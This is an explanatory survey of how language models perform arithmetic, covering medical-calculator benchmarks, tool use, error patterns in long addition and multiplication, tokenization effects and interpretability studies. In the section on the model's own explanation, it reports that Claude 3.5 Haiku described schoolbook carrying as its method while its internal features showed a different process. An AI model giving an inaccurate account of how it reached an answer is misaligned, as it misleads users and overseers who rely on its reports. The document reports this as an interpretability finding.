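The solved example doubled GPT-4's arithmetic errors, mainly because only the first mistake in each answer counts, so an arithmetic error is recorded only when the formula and values are right. Without the example, GPT-4 got both right on about 46% of the questions and then made an arithmetic error on about one in six of those. With the example, it got both right on 67% of the questions and made an arithmetic error on about one in four of those, perhaps because the additional formulas were harder to compute. The figures are approximate, since GPT-4 itself sorted the mistakes. In a sample of 200, human checkers agreed with it 89% of the time.

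One of the arithmetic errors came in a question about LDL cholesterol. GPT-4 used the correct formula and found the three values, but wrote 215 − 10 − (385 / 5) = 142. The correct result is 128. GPT-4 hadn't written out the intermediate result, 385 / 5 = 77, so it had to do the whole calculation in one step.

### Handing the arithmetic to a program

A language model can avoid errors like this by writing a program for the calculation and letting a computer run it. For the patient with the enlarged aorta, this would work as follows:

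1. The model reads the note and the question, and writes a line of Python code: `175 * 1.8**-1.154 * 78**-0.203`.
2. The software around the model recognises the code and runs it. The model takes no part in this step.
3. The software adds the result, 36.67, to the text that the model is continuing.
4. The model reports the result in a sentence, with the right unit.

If a typing error stops the code from running, the software returns an error message and the model can try again. Khandekar and colleagues allowed up to 20 attempts. With no solved example in the prompt, running code raised GPT-4's overall score from 37.9% to 48.5%. Its score on formulas for laboratory values, which often involve exponents and several operations, rose from 26.3% to 49.9%. Its score on diagnostic scales, which mostly require adding up a few points, fell from 28.3% to 23.3%, a difference of only three questions.

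The overall gain of 10.6 points is larger than the 8% of questions on which GPT-4's first error was arithmetic. Writing a program may also have reduced the model's errors with the formula, or some of the errors may have been misclassified.

But a program cannot detect that it has been given the wrong number. Suppose the patient's note also mentioned a creatinine of 1.2 from an earlier visit, and the model used that. The program would return 58.6 instead of 36.7, with no error message, and the patient's kidneys would seem much healthier than they are. Similarly, if the model wrote 175 × 1.8 instead of 175 × 1.8^−1.154, Python would calculate it without reporting an error.

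### Mistakes in the answer key

The benchmark's own answers illustrate this weakness, because they also came from programs. For *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), Artus Krohn-Grimberghe checked all 55 calculators against medical sources and found more than 20 errors. One program converted doses of fentanyl patches with a factor of 0.13 instead of 2.4, making its results about 18 times too small. Another contained the misspelling "liver_diease", so it never found the entry for liver disease and left out those points for every patient who had it.

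Some of these mistakes affected the official answers, so a model could lose points for a correct answer. Audits supervised by physicians also found questions in the original test that were ambiguous or impossible to answer. Researchers now mostly use a corrected version with 1,100 questions, called MedCalc-Bench Verified, but Krohn-Grimberghe found the mistakes in this version. Scores from different versions are also hard to compare.

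Krohn-Grimberghe also tested prompts that included the formula or scoring rules, as a doctor using an online calculator would have them. The score of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. The related GLM-4.7 rose from 36.0% to 85.5% on a quarter of the questions. Both models could run Python with or without the formula, though they weren't told to, so access to a calculator was evidently much less useful without the formula.

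Part of this gain comes from specifying which version of a formula to use, rather than from filling gaps in the models' medical knowledge. Several formulas have more than one valid version, such as the 2009 and 2021 editions of another kidney equation, and a model may remember a different version from the one the benchmark expects. In such cases the added formula works much like a codebook that states an annotation convention.

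GLM-4.6V got 198 questions wrong even in its best run, when it had the formula and some extra guidance. Krohn-Grimberghe gave those questions to GPT-5.2, a stronger reasoning model, along with the formula, web search and other tools, and it solved 140. Of the remaining 58, 19 appeared to result from flaws in the benchmark, 10 were unclear and 29 were probably real errors by the model. GPT-5.2 would score between 94.7% and 97.4% on the whole test if it also solved every question that GLM-4.6V got right, which is a reasonable but untested assumption.

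Krohn-Grimberghe estimates that remembering the formula accounts for about 30 points of the test's difficulty, arithmetic for 5 to 13, and reading the note for 3 to 5. The experiment directly supports the first figure. The other two are much less certain, because GPT-5.2 is probably better than GLM-4.6V at both reading notes and calculating.

Training can also teach a model the formulas. Khandekar and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on about 10,000 solved questions and raised its score from 10.8% to 49.2%, almost as high as GPT-4's best. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) introduced a larger test with more than 700 kinds of calculation. A 32-billion-weight model trained with rewards for good answers got the best results at the time on this test and MedCalc-Bench. However, a model trained this way may need more training whenever doctors revise a formula, while a program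 or a prompt is easy to change.

### One model to write the program, another to read the note

In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (October 2026), Zhong, Luo and colleagues split the work between two models. GPT-5.5 wrote a program for each of the 55 calculators, using rules from medical websites. The researchers tested each program on eight solved questions, and GPT-5.5 had up to four rounds to fix any errors. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that they had fine-tuned for this job, then read each patient note and filled in a form with the values the program needed. The program calculated the answer, so no language model had to remember a formula or do arithmetic while answering a question.

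This system got 86.7% of the answers right on the corrected benchmark. The best result from a prompt with one solved example was 62.7%, and fine-tuning Qwen3-8B to do the whole task by itself gave 69.5%.

Most of the remaining errors came from reading the notes or from the form in which the benchmark wanted the answer. Qwen3-8B extracted 97.5% of the values correctly, which sounds almost perfect. But a calculator needs about six values on average. If mistakes were independent and each one spoiled the answer, all six would be right in only

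$$0.975^6 \approx 0.86$$

of cases, close to the score of the whole system. In reality some wrong values make no difference to the result, so this is only a rough guide.

Storing the programs also makes them easier to inspect, because a doctor can check one kidney formula instead of thousands of calculations. The eight test questions are a weaker safeguard, as Zhong, Luo and colleagues acknowledge, because they were drawn at random and may not cover every branch of a program. If none of the eight patients had liver disease, a misspelling like the one in the benchmark could pass the test and then give every later patient with liver disease a wrong score.

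## Adding and multiplying long numbers

Errors on the medical questions could come from arithmetic or from other causes. Tests of only addition or multiplication measure arithmetic on its own. In one of the first, in early 2023, ChatGPT and GPT-4 each failed all 25 multiplications of whole numbers up to 100,000. Models have improved greatly, but in February 2026 researchers at Google reported that leading models still made mistakes in addition when the numbers were long enough.

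### 401 calculations in 2023

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) wrote 401 calculations for *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?*, from 5 + 9 to logarithms and long expressions with brackets, and gave them all to ChatGPT. They used GPT-4 through its chat window, which limited the number of requests, so they tested it only on the types of problem that ChatGPT had not answered perfectly.

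| Type of problem | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 97% | 99% |
| Multiplication | 65% | 67% |
| Division | 80% | 100% |
| Powers | 50% | 50% |
| Trigonometry | 44% | 68% |
| Long expressions with brackets | 68% | 96% |
| All 401 | 74% | 84% |

The multiplication score of 67% averages results that were nearly all or nothing, depending on the difficulty of the problem. Both models could do the easier problems, such as 78 × 64, but neither solved any of the 25 hard ones, such as 45,960 × 59,693.

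The wrong answers were often close. For 71,786 × 21,638, ChatGPT gave 1,551,402,068 instead of 1,553,305,468. Its answer is about 0.1% too low, and the first three and last two digits are right. Calculators don't make this kind of mistake, so Yuan and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT was not using one.

Telling ChatGPT that it was "an accurate calculator" raised its overall score by one point. Asking it to solve each problem step by step lowered the score from 74% to 66%. ChatGPT already wrote out its steps for long expressions without being asked, so the instruction added little there. Its steps could also be too large. In one expression, it correctly simplified the brackets to 46 × 1,353 + 14, but then did the multiplication in a single step and wrote 62,338 instead of 62,238.

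### A calculation as a graph of steps

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied how accuracy depends on the length of the numbers. When multiplying two three-digit numbers, ChatGPT was right 55% of the time and GPT-4 59%. With longer numbers, accuracy fell to almost zero.

They describe a calculation as a graph, in which each intermediate result is a point and arrows connect it to the results that depend on it. Long multiplication of 7 × 49 goes like this:

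1. Multiply 7 by 9 to get 63.
2. Write 3 and carry 6.
3. Multiply 7 by 4 to get 28.
4. Add the carried 6 to get 34.
5. Put 34 in front of the 3 to get 343.

Suppose a model makes a mistake in the first step and gets 53. Dziri and colleagues call this a local error. The model then carries 5, adds 28 and 5 to get 33, and answers 333. The 33 is a propagated error, because the addition was right but one of the numbers in it was wrong.

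When GPT-4 wrote out its steps, propagated errors were usually more common than local ones. Dziri and colleagues take this as a sign that models can do single steps but fail to combine them. This is weak evidence, because one early mistake spoils every later result that depends on it. A person who combined the steps perfectly but sometimes misremembered the times tables would show the same pattern.

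The graph also shows why length matters so much. If each of $n$ steps goes wrong independently with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance that all of them are right is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

Dziri and colleagues prove that the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially in this way, except in the rare cases where a wrong intermediate result still leads to the right answer. For multiplication, $n$ grows quickly. Multiplying two three-digit numbers requires 9 single-digit products, and multiplying two five-digit numbers requires 25.

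GPT-4's accuracy fell faster as the numbers got longer than a constant error rate would predict. If all its mistakes on three-digit numbers came from the 9 digit products, 59% accuracy would mean it got each product right 94.3% of the time. It should then have solved about 23% of the five-digit multiplications, and at that rate it would fail all 25 of Yuan and colleagues' hard problems only about once in 700 tries. The two tests used different prompts, so the comparison is rough. Longer multiplications also involve more additions and carries, and each step may become harder when there is more to keep track of.

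The same picture explains why ChatGPT got the first and last digits of 1,553,305,468 right. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers (6 × 8 = 48, which ends in 8). The first digit depends mostly on their first digits. Dziri and colleagues calculate that, for two five-digit numbers, knowing both first digits removes 79% of the uncertainty about the first digit of the product. The middle digits depend on nearly all the digits of both numbers. For example, the fifth column from the right is the sum of five products of single digits, plus anything carried from the columns to its right.

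There are few enough short multiplications for a model to memorize them. Two-digit numbers form only 8,100 pairs, so *Close enough?* (2026), a study of small open models, could test them all. Five-digit numbers form 8.1 billion. After Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, it was nearly perfect on numbers of the lengths it had trained on but improved little on longer ones. Training it on written steps had the same result. They estimated that fine-tuning it on every multiplication up to five digits would cost $12 million, or $700 million with the steps written out.

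From this they argue that models match patterns from training and may be inherently limited at long calculations. Their results support the first claim for GPT-3. The second depends on the proof's assumptions, which give a model little chance of recovering from a mistake. A model that checks and corrects its work can do better, and the error rate per step can also fall. Later models have mastered five-digit multiplication, but a model that makes any errors and cannot correct them will eventually fail as the numbers get longer.

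### Sums of up to 100 digits

Addition should be much easier, since two numbers with 50 digits need only 50 column sums. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) generated 10,000 random sums, 100 for each length from 1 to 100 digits, with both numbers in a sum the same length. The prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B. They also ran Gemini 2.5 Pro with permission to execute code.

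Bie and colleagues scored replies generously, ignoring commas and accepting a reply if any number in it was correct. For a sum of 1,234, the reply "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" would count as correct.

Without code, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Larger models generally did better. But models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones, which would not happen if each extra digit simply led to more mistakes.

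Bie and colleagues' comment that AI systems "fail to keep pace with kindergartners" at simple tasks is unfair for most of this test. Hardly anyone can add two 50-digit numbers by writing down only the answer, starting from the left. The prompt asked the models to do this, although some of them can use hidden reasoning before they reply. Bie and colleagues tried several other prompts, but none gave significantly better accuracy.

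They then found two patterns that cover most of the wrong answers. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. In a close carry error, it gets a borderline carry wrong.

| Model | Errors that fit either pattern | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 |
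| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 |

These figures are shares of each model's mistakes, so a model with a high figure may still have made few mistakes. Most of the mistakes by Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were misalignments, and most of those by Claude Opus 4.1 were close carries. Some of the rest were runaway answers, which were at least 50% longer than the correct sum and sometimes ran to thousands of digits.

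### Shifted digits

Here is a sum done correctly, and again with the first number one place too far to the left:

$$\begin{array}{rr}
\text{Aligned} & \text{Shifted}\\
555{,}555 & 5{,}555{,}550\\
+\ 123{,}456 & +\ 123{,}456\\
\hline
679{,}011 & 5{,}679{,}006
\end{array}$$

A person adding on paper writes one number under the other and can see whether the columns line up, but a model receives both numbers in a single line of text and has to work out which digits share a place value.

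Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched the sum produced by shifting one of the numbers up to ten places. They checked only six digits because models tend to make further mistakes later in the answer. A random answer would match about 0.002% of the time, so very few of the matches can be coincidences. One shift can make almost every digit wrong, whereas a close carry error usually leaves most of the answer correct.

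The shift seems to come from the model being off by one token. The Gemini and Gemma models, which read each digit as a separate token, typically shifted a number by one place. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which read up to three digits as one token, most often shifted it by three.

### Digits in groups of three

GPT-5 was more accurate on numbers whose length was a multiple of three. It splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, with any leftover digits at the end. The nine-digit number 123456789 becomes 123, 456 and 789, the same groups that commas would mark. The eight-digit number 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78, which don't match the millions and thousands in 12,345,678. The "456", for example, stands for 45,600.

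Reading several digits at once is not necessarily bad for addition. The models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, and Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help if they all have the same length. Their evidence is correlational, since they could not change how GPT-5 splits numbers.

Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, had found a way to change it in older models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split numbers in the same way as GPT-5, but a comma always becomes a separate token. Writing 8,302,080 instead of 8302080 therefore forces the model to group the digits from the right:

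| | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commas | 830 208 0 | 352 945 6 | 118 315 36 |
| Commas | 8 302 080 | 3 529 456 | 11 831 536 |

With commas, each group in the answer is the sum of the two groups above it: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11. In other sums, a group may also receive a carried 1. Without commas, adding the groups this way produces none of the groups in the answer.

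Singh and Strouse tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 90 sums of numbers with seven to nine digits, with eight solved examples in each prompt. Writing the numbers with commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

The direction of the grouping is by far the best explanation for why commas helped. The models could also have been more used to large numbers with commas, because people often write them that way, but GPT-3.5 did about as well when Singh and Strouse used spaces, full stops, dollar signs or "#" instead. Commas also add tokens, which give the model more computation before it finishes its answer, but neither adding extra spaces nor grouping the digits from the left brought the same improvement.

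GPT-3.5's mistakes followed a pattern. When the sum was as long as the longer of the two numbers, the model did almost as well without commas as with them. But when the sum had an extra digit, as in the example above, it was right only 8.25% of the time. In nearly all of the failures, it got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The model seems to have followed a fixed procedure that fails when the groups of digits in the answer don't match those in the question. Random guessing or a vague memory of similar sums would be unlikely to produce such regular errors.

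The models could also fix the problem themselves. When the solved examples showed the sum copied out with commas before the answer, GPT-3.5 did the same and performed nearly as well as if the commas had been there from the start. Putting commas only in the answer helped less. The effect was weaker in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo, and the pattern in GPT-5's scores suggests that it persisted in 2025.

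### Close carries

People add from right to left because carries move to the left. A language model writes the leftmost digit first, so it needs to know about a carry before it has written the digits that cause it. Compare two sums:

$$\begin{aligned}352 + 447 &= 799\\ 356 + 447 &= 803\end{aligned}$$

The two sums differ only in the last digit of the first number, yet every digit of the answer is different. In both, the tens digits add up to 9, so the tens column produces a carry only if the units column does. In the first sum, the units produce no carry. In the second, 6 + 7 makes 13, and the carried 1 raises the tens to 10, which carries another 1 into the hundreds. A model that writes the first digit of the answer without using the units digits can't reliably choose between 7 and 8.

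Bie and colleagues call a column close if its total, including any carry into it, is 9 or 10. In each wrong answer, they looked at the column just to the right of the leftmost wrong digit. If that column added up to 9 and the wrong digit was 1 too high, the model had apparently carried when it should not have. If the column added up to 10 and the digit was 1 too low, the model had apparently forgotten to carry. A random wrong digit would meet one of these conditions only about 2% of the time, so the pattern is very unlikely to be chance.

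This can also explain why Singh and Strouse found no connection between GPT-3.5's accuracy and the number of carries in a sum. Most carries are easy to predict. For example, a column containing 8 and 7 produces a carry whatever is to its right. After Singh and Strouse added commas, GPT-3.5 made only 25 mistakes in 1,300 sums. In 24 of them, a digit was off by one, always at the end of a token, where a carry from the next group arrives.

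About 20% of columns in a random sum are close, so two 75-digit numbers have about 15 close carries. Bie and colleagues propose that a model gets each one wrong independently with the same probability $p$, which makes its chance of getting all $n$ right $(1-p)^n$. They credit the AI researcher Yann LeCun with this model of errors, and it has the same form as Dziri and colleagues' formula. With an error rate of 2% per close carry, the result is

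$$(1-0.02)^{15} \approx 0.74$$

A model that handles 98% of close carries correctly would get about 8% of 20-digit sums wrong, since each has about four close carries. It would get about a quarter of 75-digit sums wrong.

To test the idea, Bie and colleagues took only the sums with exactly 15 close carries and chose $p$ for each model to match its overall error rate. They then counted how many close carries the model got right before its first mistake. If mistakes are independent, the chance of exactly $i$ successes and then an error is $p(1-p)^i$. The results were close to this for most models, especially Gemma 3 27B, though several models made fewer mistakes than expected at the last close carry.

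The test is not very demanding, because at an error rate of 2% the formula predicts that the first mistake comes almost as often at the fifteenth close carry (1.5% of sums) as at the first (2.0%). It would be more informative to check whether the same $p$ also predicts a model's accuracy on sums with 5 or 25 close carries. Still, the results give no sign that one carrying mistake makes the next more likely, a pattern we would expect if a model's procedure sometimes broke down completely.

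### What a program fixes

When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it usually wrote a short Python script for the sum, and it was the only system whose accuracy did not drop significantly as the numbers grew. It still made some mistakes, sometimes because it did not use the tool and sometimes because it miscopied the program's correct answer. A model writes a 100-digit number as a series of tokens and can get any of them wrong, even when copying. Software that shows the program's output directly to the user would avoid these copying errors.

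For people, arithmetic is the foundation for advanced mathematics. Bie and colleagues chose addition partly because AI systems seem not to follow this pattern. They note that models from Google and OpenAI had already won medals in international mathematics competitions. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

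A difference in conditions helps explain how models can have these successes and still make mistakes in addition. A model working on a proof can write as much as it needs, go back over its argument and use other software, and a computer can check each step. None of this is possible when a model has to write the sum of two 60-digit numbers from left to right. Failing at such a sum is therefore weak evidence of how well a model can work on a proof.

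### Multiplication with long reasoning

Tests of the same model with more and less reasoning show how much these conditions matter. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, gave eight leading models calculations with numbers of up to 15 significant digits, including decimals. These are GPT-5's scores at the lowest and highest reasoning settings:

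| | Minimal reasoning | Maximal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 76.6% | 98.4% |
| Multiplication | 14.2% | 97.8% |

Reasoning helped much more with multiplication than with addition, as we would expect, since multiplication takes more steps. Adding two 15-digit numbers takes 15 column sums, but multiplying them takes 225 single-digit multiplications, and then the 15 resulting rows must be added. On the harder kinds of calculation, models needed between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single problem. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators, but they could not be certain that the commercial models used no tools, so they treat the scores as upper limits.

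*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports weaker results from April 2026. Leading models stayed above 50% accuracy on multiplications of up to eight digits, smaller models' accuracy fell sharply at four digits, and all of them failed at 15. They could still add long numbers. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because GPT-5's 97.8% is an average over short and long numbers, and the model was using its maximum amount of reasoning.

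Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, tested models including several newer than GPT-5. They presented the same multiplications as typed digits, number words, pictures and, for some models, speech. They measured difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits by the number of nonzero digits. For example, 47 × 36 scores 4 × 4 = 16. The product 5,000 × 3,000 also scores 16, because it has eight digits but only two are nonzero. Without zeros, multiplying two three-digit numbers scores 36, two four-digit numbers 64 and two five-digit numbers 100.

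For each model, they fitted a curve that predicts accuracy from this measure. For typed digits, the curves give these approximate values:

| Model | 3 × 3 digits | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 18% | under 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 21% | under 1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 98% | 67% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 68% | 1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 97% | 72% | 8% |

Three-digit multiplication, on which GPT-4 scored 59% in 2023, had become almost routine for these models, but they still did very badly with five digits. The values are rough because the difficulty measure explains only about 40% to 65% of the variation in their results.

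Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than any of them. It made no mistakes on the original problems, which went up to a difficulty of 100, so Balter and colleagues gave it harder ones. It began making mistakes at about 360, a level that includes 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. It also took over an hour for each form of the test, while other models took minutes, and produced at least ten times as many tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro may be better at arithmetic in other ways too, but GPT-5's scores show that longer reasoning alone can make a difference of this size.

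The form of the question mattered less than the length of the numbers. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 50% accuracy at a difficulty between 52 and 54, whether the numbers were presented as digits, words, pictures or speech. Form made more difference to Grok 4.20, which had 50% accuracy at a difficulty of 70 for typed digits, 62 for pictures of digits and 51 for pictures of number words. In a separate check, models recognised the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time in every form, so most of the errors came from the multiplication.

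It makes little sense for a model to use thousands of tokens on one product when a program can calculate it at once. But Kreitner and colleagues point out that handing every calculation to a program takes time, and that the model has to recognise each one and set it up correctly. They propose BitTokens, which store a whole number in a single token, in the binary form that computers use. Small language models they trained with BitTokens learned to do basic arithmetic almost perfectly without writing out any steps. With one token per number, a model cannot misalign groups of digits, and it does not have to write the first digit of the answer before the last.

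## What happens inside a model when it calculates

Tests of long sums show where a model goes wrong. To find out how it reaches its answers, researchers record the activity inside the network, change parts of it and see what happens. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They found that it adds 36 and 59 by estimating the size of the sum and, in parallel, working out its last digit.

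### Two paths to 95

A language model consists of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then thousands of neurons process the information at each token. A neuron is a unit whose activity is a single number. One neuron often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the neurons, made of 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "this number ends in 6".

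When Haiku processes "36+59=", two groups of features lead to the answer:

| | Size of the sum | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| What the features detect | A number near 36 and one near 60 | A number ending in 6 and one ending in 9 |
| What they conclude | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

The sizes are approximate because each of these features responds to a range of numbers. Both groups raise the scores of the answers that fit them. The answer 95 fits both, and it is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

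Neither path carries a 1, because the estimate already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9 = 15. In this simplified picture, the method works if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. An estimate of 89 would give 85.

The model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people do. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper that describes the method, explain why it needs such a table. A unit adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. Suppose that a unit should respond whenever two digits add up to 5. If the first digit $a$ contributes $u(a)$ and the second digit $b$ contributes $v(b)$, then

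$$[u(1)+v(4)] + [u(2)+v(3)] = [u(1)+v(3)] + [u(2)+v(4)]$$

If a unit's combined input is above its threshold for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be above the threshold for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so the unit will wrongly respond to a sum that isn't 5. The network avoids this by first recognising particular combinations, such as 6 and 9, and then grouping them by result.

### Interfering with the sum

The features belong to the substitute model, so the account is a hypothesis until someone tests it on Haiku itself. Ameisen and colleagues tested it by reversing the activity of one group of features at a time in Haiku.

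When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path broke down, but the estimate of about 92 stayed mostly intact. Haiku then gave 98 with high confidence. That answer has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the remaining 9 twice. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, whereas using the 6 twice would have given 92, so they warn against reading too much into the exact digits. Suppressing the features for size disrupted the estimate but not the last-digit path.

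The better evidence against schoolbook addition is that the model still produced the estimate when the last-digit path failed. In schoolbook addition, the tens digit cannot be worked out until the carry from the units is known. The wrong answers would not rule out schoolbook addition on their own, since 39 + 59 is also 98 and 36 + 55 is also 91.

Lindsey and colleagues also found the "6 plus 9" feature active in texts that contain no sums. One was a list of references that cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1995 (1959 + 36), the year Haiku predicted. When the researchers replaced "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. The citation did not include the number 1959, so the model had to supply it before adding. This is hard to explain if the model had only memorised answers to written sums.

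The method has large gaps. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The method also doesn't explain why the model moves information between tokens.

### The model's own explanation

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, its reply described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. They also traced the features behind the answer in this conversation and found the same ones as before, so the description was wrong.

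According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, where people usually describe carrying the 1. It learned to add separately, as training adjusted its weights until the answers came out right, so its explanation may not match what the network does.

Haiku wrote its explanation after it had answered 95, so the explanation could not have helped it reach the answer, as writing out the steps first might have. Asking a chatbot afterwards how it did a sum is therefore a poor way to find out.

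### Many rules of thumb

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar mixture of partial methods, which they call a "bag of heuristics", in four open models. They used addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems in which every number, including the answer, fitted into a single token.

One of their examples is 226 − 68 = 158. A neuron in Llama3-8B becomes active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of all 31 numbers in that range. If another neuron favoured results ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would fit both. Each neuron contributes a little, and with enough of them the right answer usually gets the highest score.

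Nikankin and colleagues examined the 3,200 neurons in the middle and late layers that mattered most for each of the four arithmetic operations. They matched 91% of these neurons to a recognisable rule, such as whether the result falls in a certain range or whether the first number is even. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 points on problems to which the rule applied, and generally by less on other problems. The drop was only partial because each answer depends on several rules.

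The models' mistakes seem to come from weaker support for the correct answer rather than from a shortage of rules. The problems Llama3-8B got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than those it got right, but together these neurons supported the correct answer less. A rule may, for example, fail to respond to some problems it should cover. The difference in support was small and came from 100 problems, so this explanation is tentative.

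### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examines how models represent numbers. It studies three models adding two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

Inside the network, a number is represented by a long list of values. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that much of the pattern in these lists comes from one quantity that grows steadily with the number and four that move around circles, returning to the same point each time the number increases by 2, 5, 10 and 100 respectively. Combining steady growth with movement around a circle produces a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

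On such a circle, addition becomes rotation, which is why the proposed method is called the Clock. Each step of 1 turns the 10-circle by 36°. The number 36 is therefore at 6 × 36° = 216°, ignoring full turns, and 59 is at 9 × 36° = 324°. Together they make 540°, or one full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5. On the 100-circle, each step is 3.6°:

$$36 \times 3.6^\circ + 59 \times 3.6^\circ = 129.6^\circ + 212.4^\circ = 342^\circ = 95 \times 3.6^\circ$$

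The 100-circle could give the last two digits by itself if the angles were exact. But 94, 95 and 96 are so close together on it that a small error would give the wrong number. They are ten times as far apart on the 10-circle, which helps the model choose between them.

To check that GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum and replaced its internal state for the first number with the state for another number. This raised the score of the answer to the new sum by 8.34. Inserting only a helix fitted to the new number raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much, while a fitted polynomial curve with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09.

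They did not find the step that performs the rotation, so this part of the Clock remains a hypothesis. The helix also explains other calculations less well. For multiplication by 1.5, it had 66% of the effect of the full state.

### Do these accounts agree?

"Arithmetic without algorithms" and the paper on the Clock algorithm both study GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They mostly describe different parts of the same process, though their accounts sound incompatible. A neuron that responds to one region of the 10-circle is active for numbers with certain last digits, so it looks like a rule of thumb. Ameisen and colleagues say that their findings broadly agree with the rules of thumb, and that Haiku's features are essentially high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method.

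The three accounts do not fully match. Some of Haiku's features, such as one for numbers beginning with 9, do not fit on any of the circles. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules, whereas the features in Haiku build on one another. Still, all three include separate information about a number's size and its digits, and none of them describes the model working through columns from right to left.

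They also leave out long numbers. When 36, 59 and 95 are single tokens, the model needs only one pass to produce the answer. The carry-noise account concerns models that read and write one digit at a time:

| Account | Models | Calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Two paths | Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller Anthropic model | Sums of two numbers up to 99 |
| Rules of thumb | Llama3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Four operations on short numbers |
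| Helix | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | Mainly sums of two numbers up to 99 |
| Carry noise | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-4B | Sums of three or more long numbers |

### Noise near a carry

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, mainly studied how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates each carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down.

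For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the columns to the right add up to 14 (tens) and 11 (units). Wen and colleagues define the "carry potential" as

$$\Phi = \frac{14}{10} + \frac{11}{100} = 1.51$$

The whole-number part, 1, is the correct carry. If 181 replaces 136, the columns add up to 19 and 6, so $\Phi$ is 1.96. The carry is still 1, but if the model overestimates $\Phi$ by just 0.04, it will carry 2 and write 7 in the hundreds place instead of 6.

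Suppose the model's estimate is off by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance of a mistake then depends on how close $\Phi$ is to a whole number. Wen and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's errors fitted this pattern well with $\sigma \approx 0.05$ (R² = 0.80). With that $\sigma$, the chance of a wrong carry is about 21% when $\Phi$ is 1.96 and practically zero when it is 1.51.

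The account also fits the close carry errors that Bie and colleagues found in larger commercial models, because a column total of 9 or 10 gives a $\Phi$ between 0.9 and 1.1 for the next digit.

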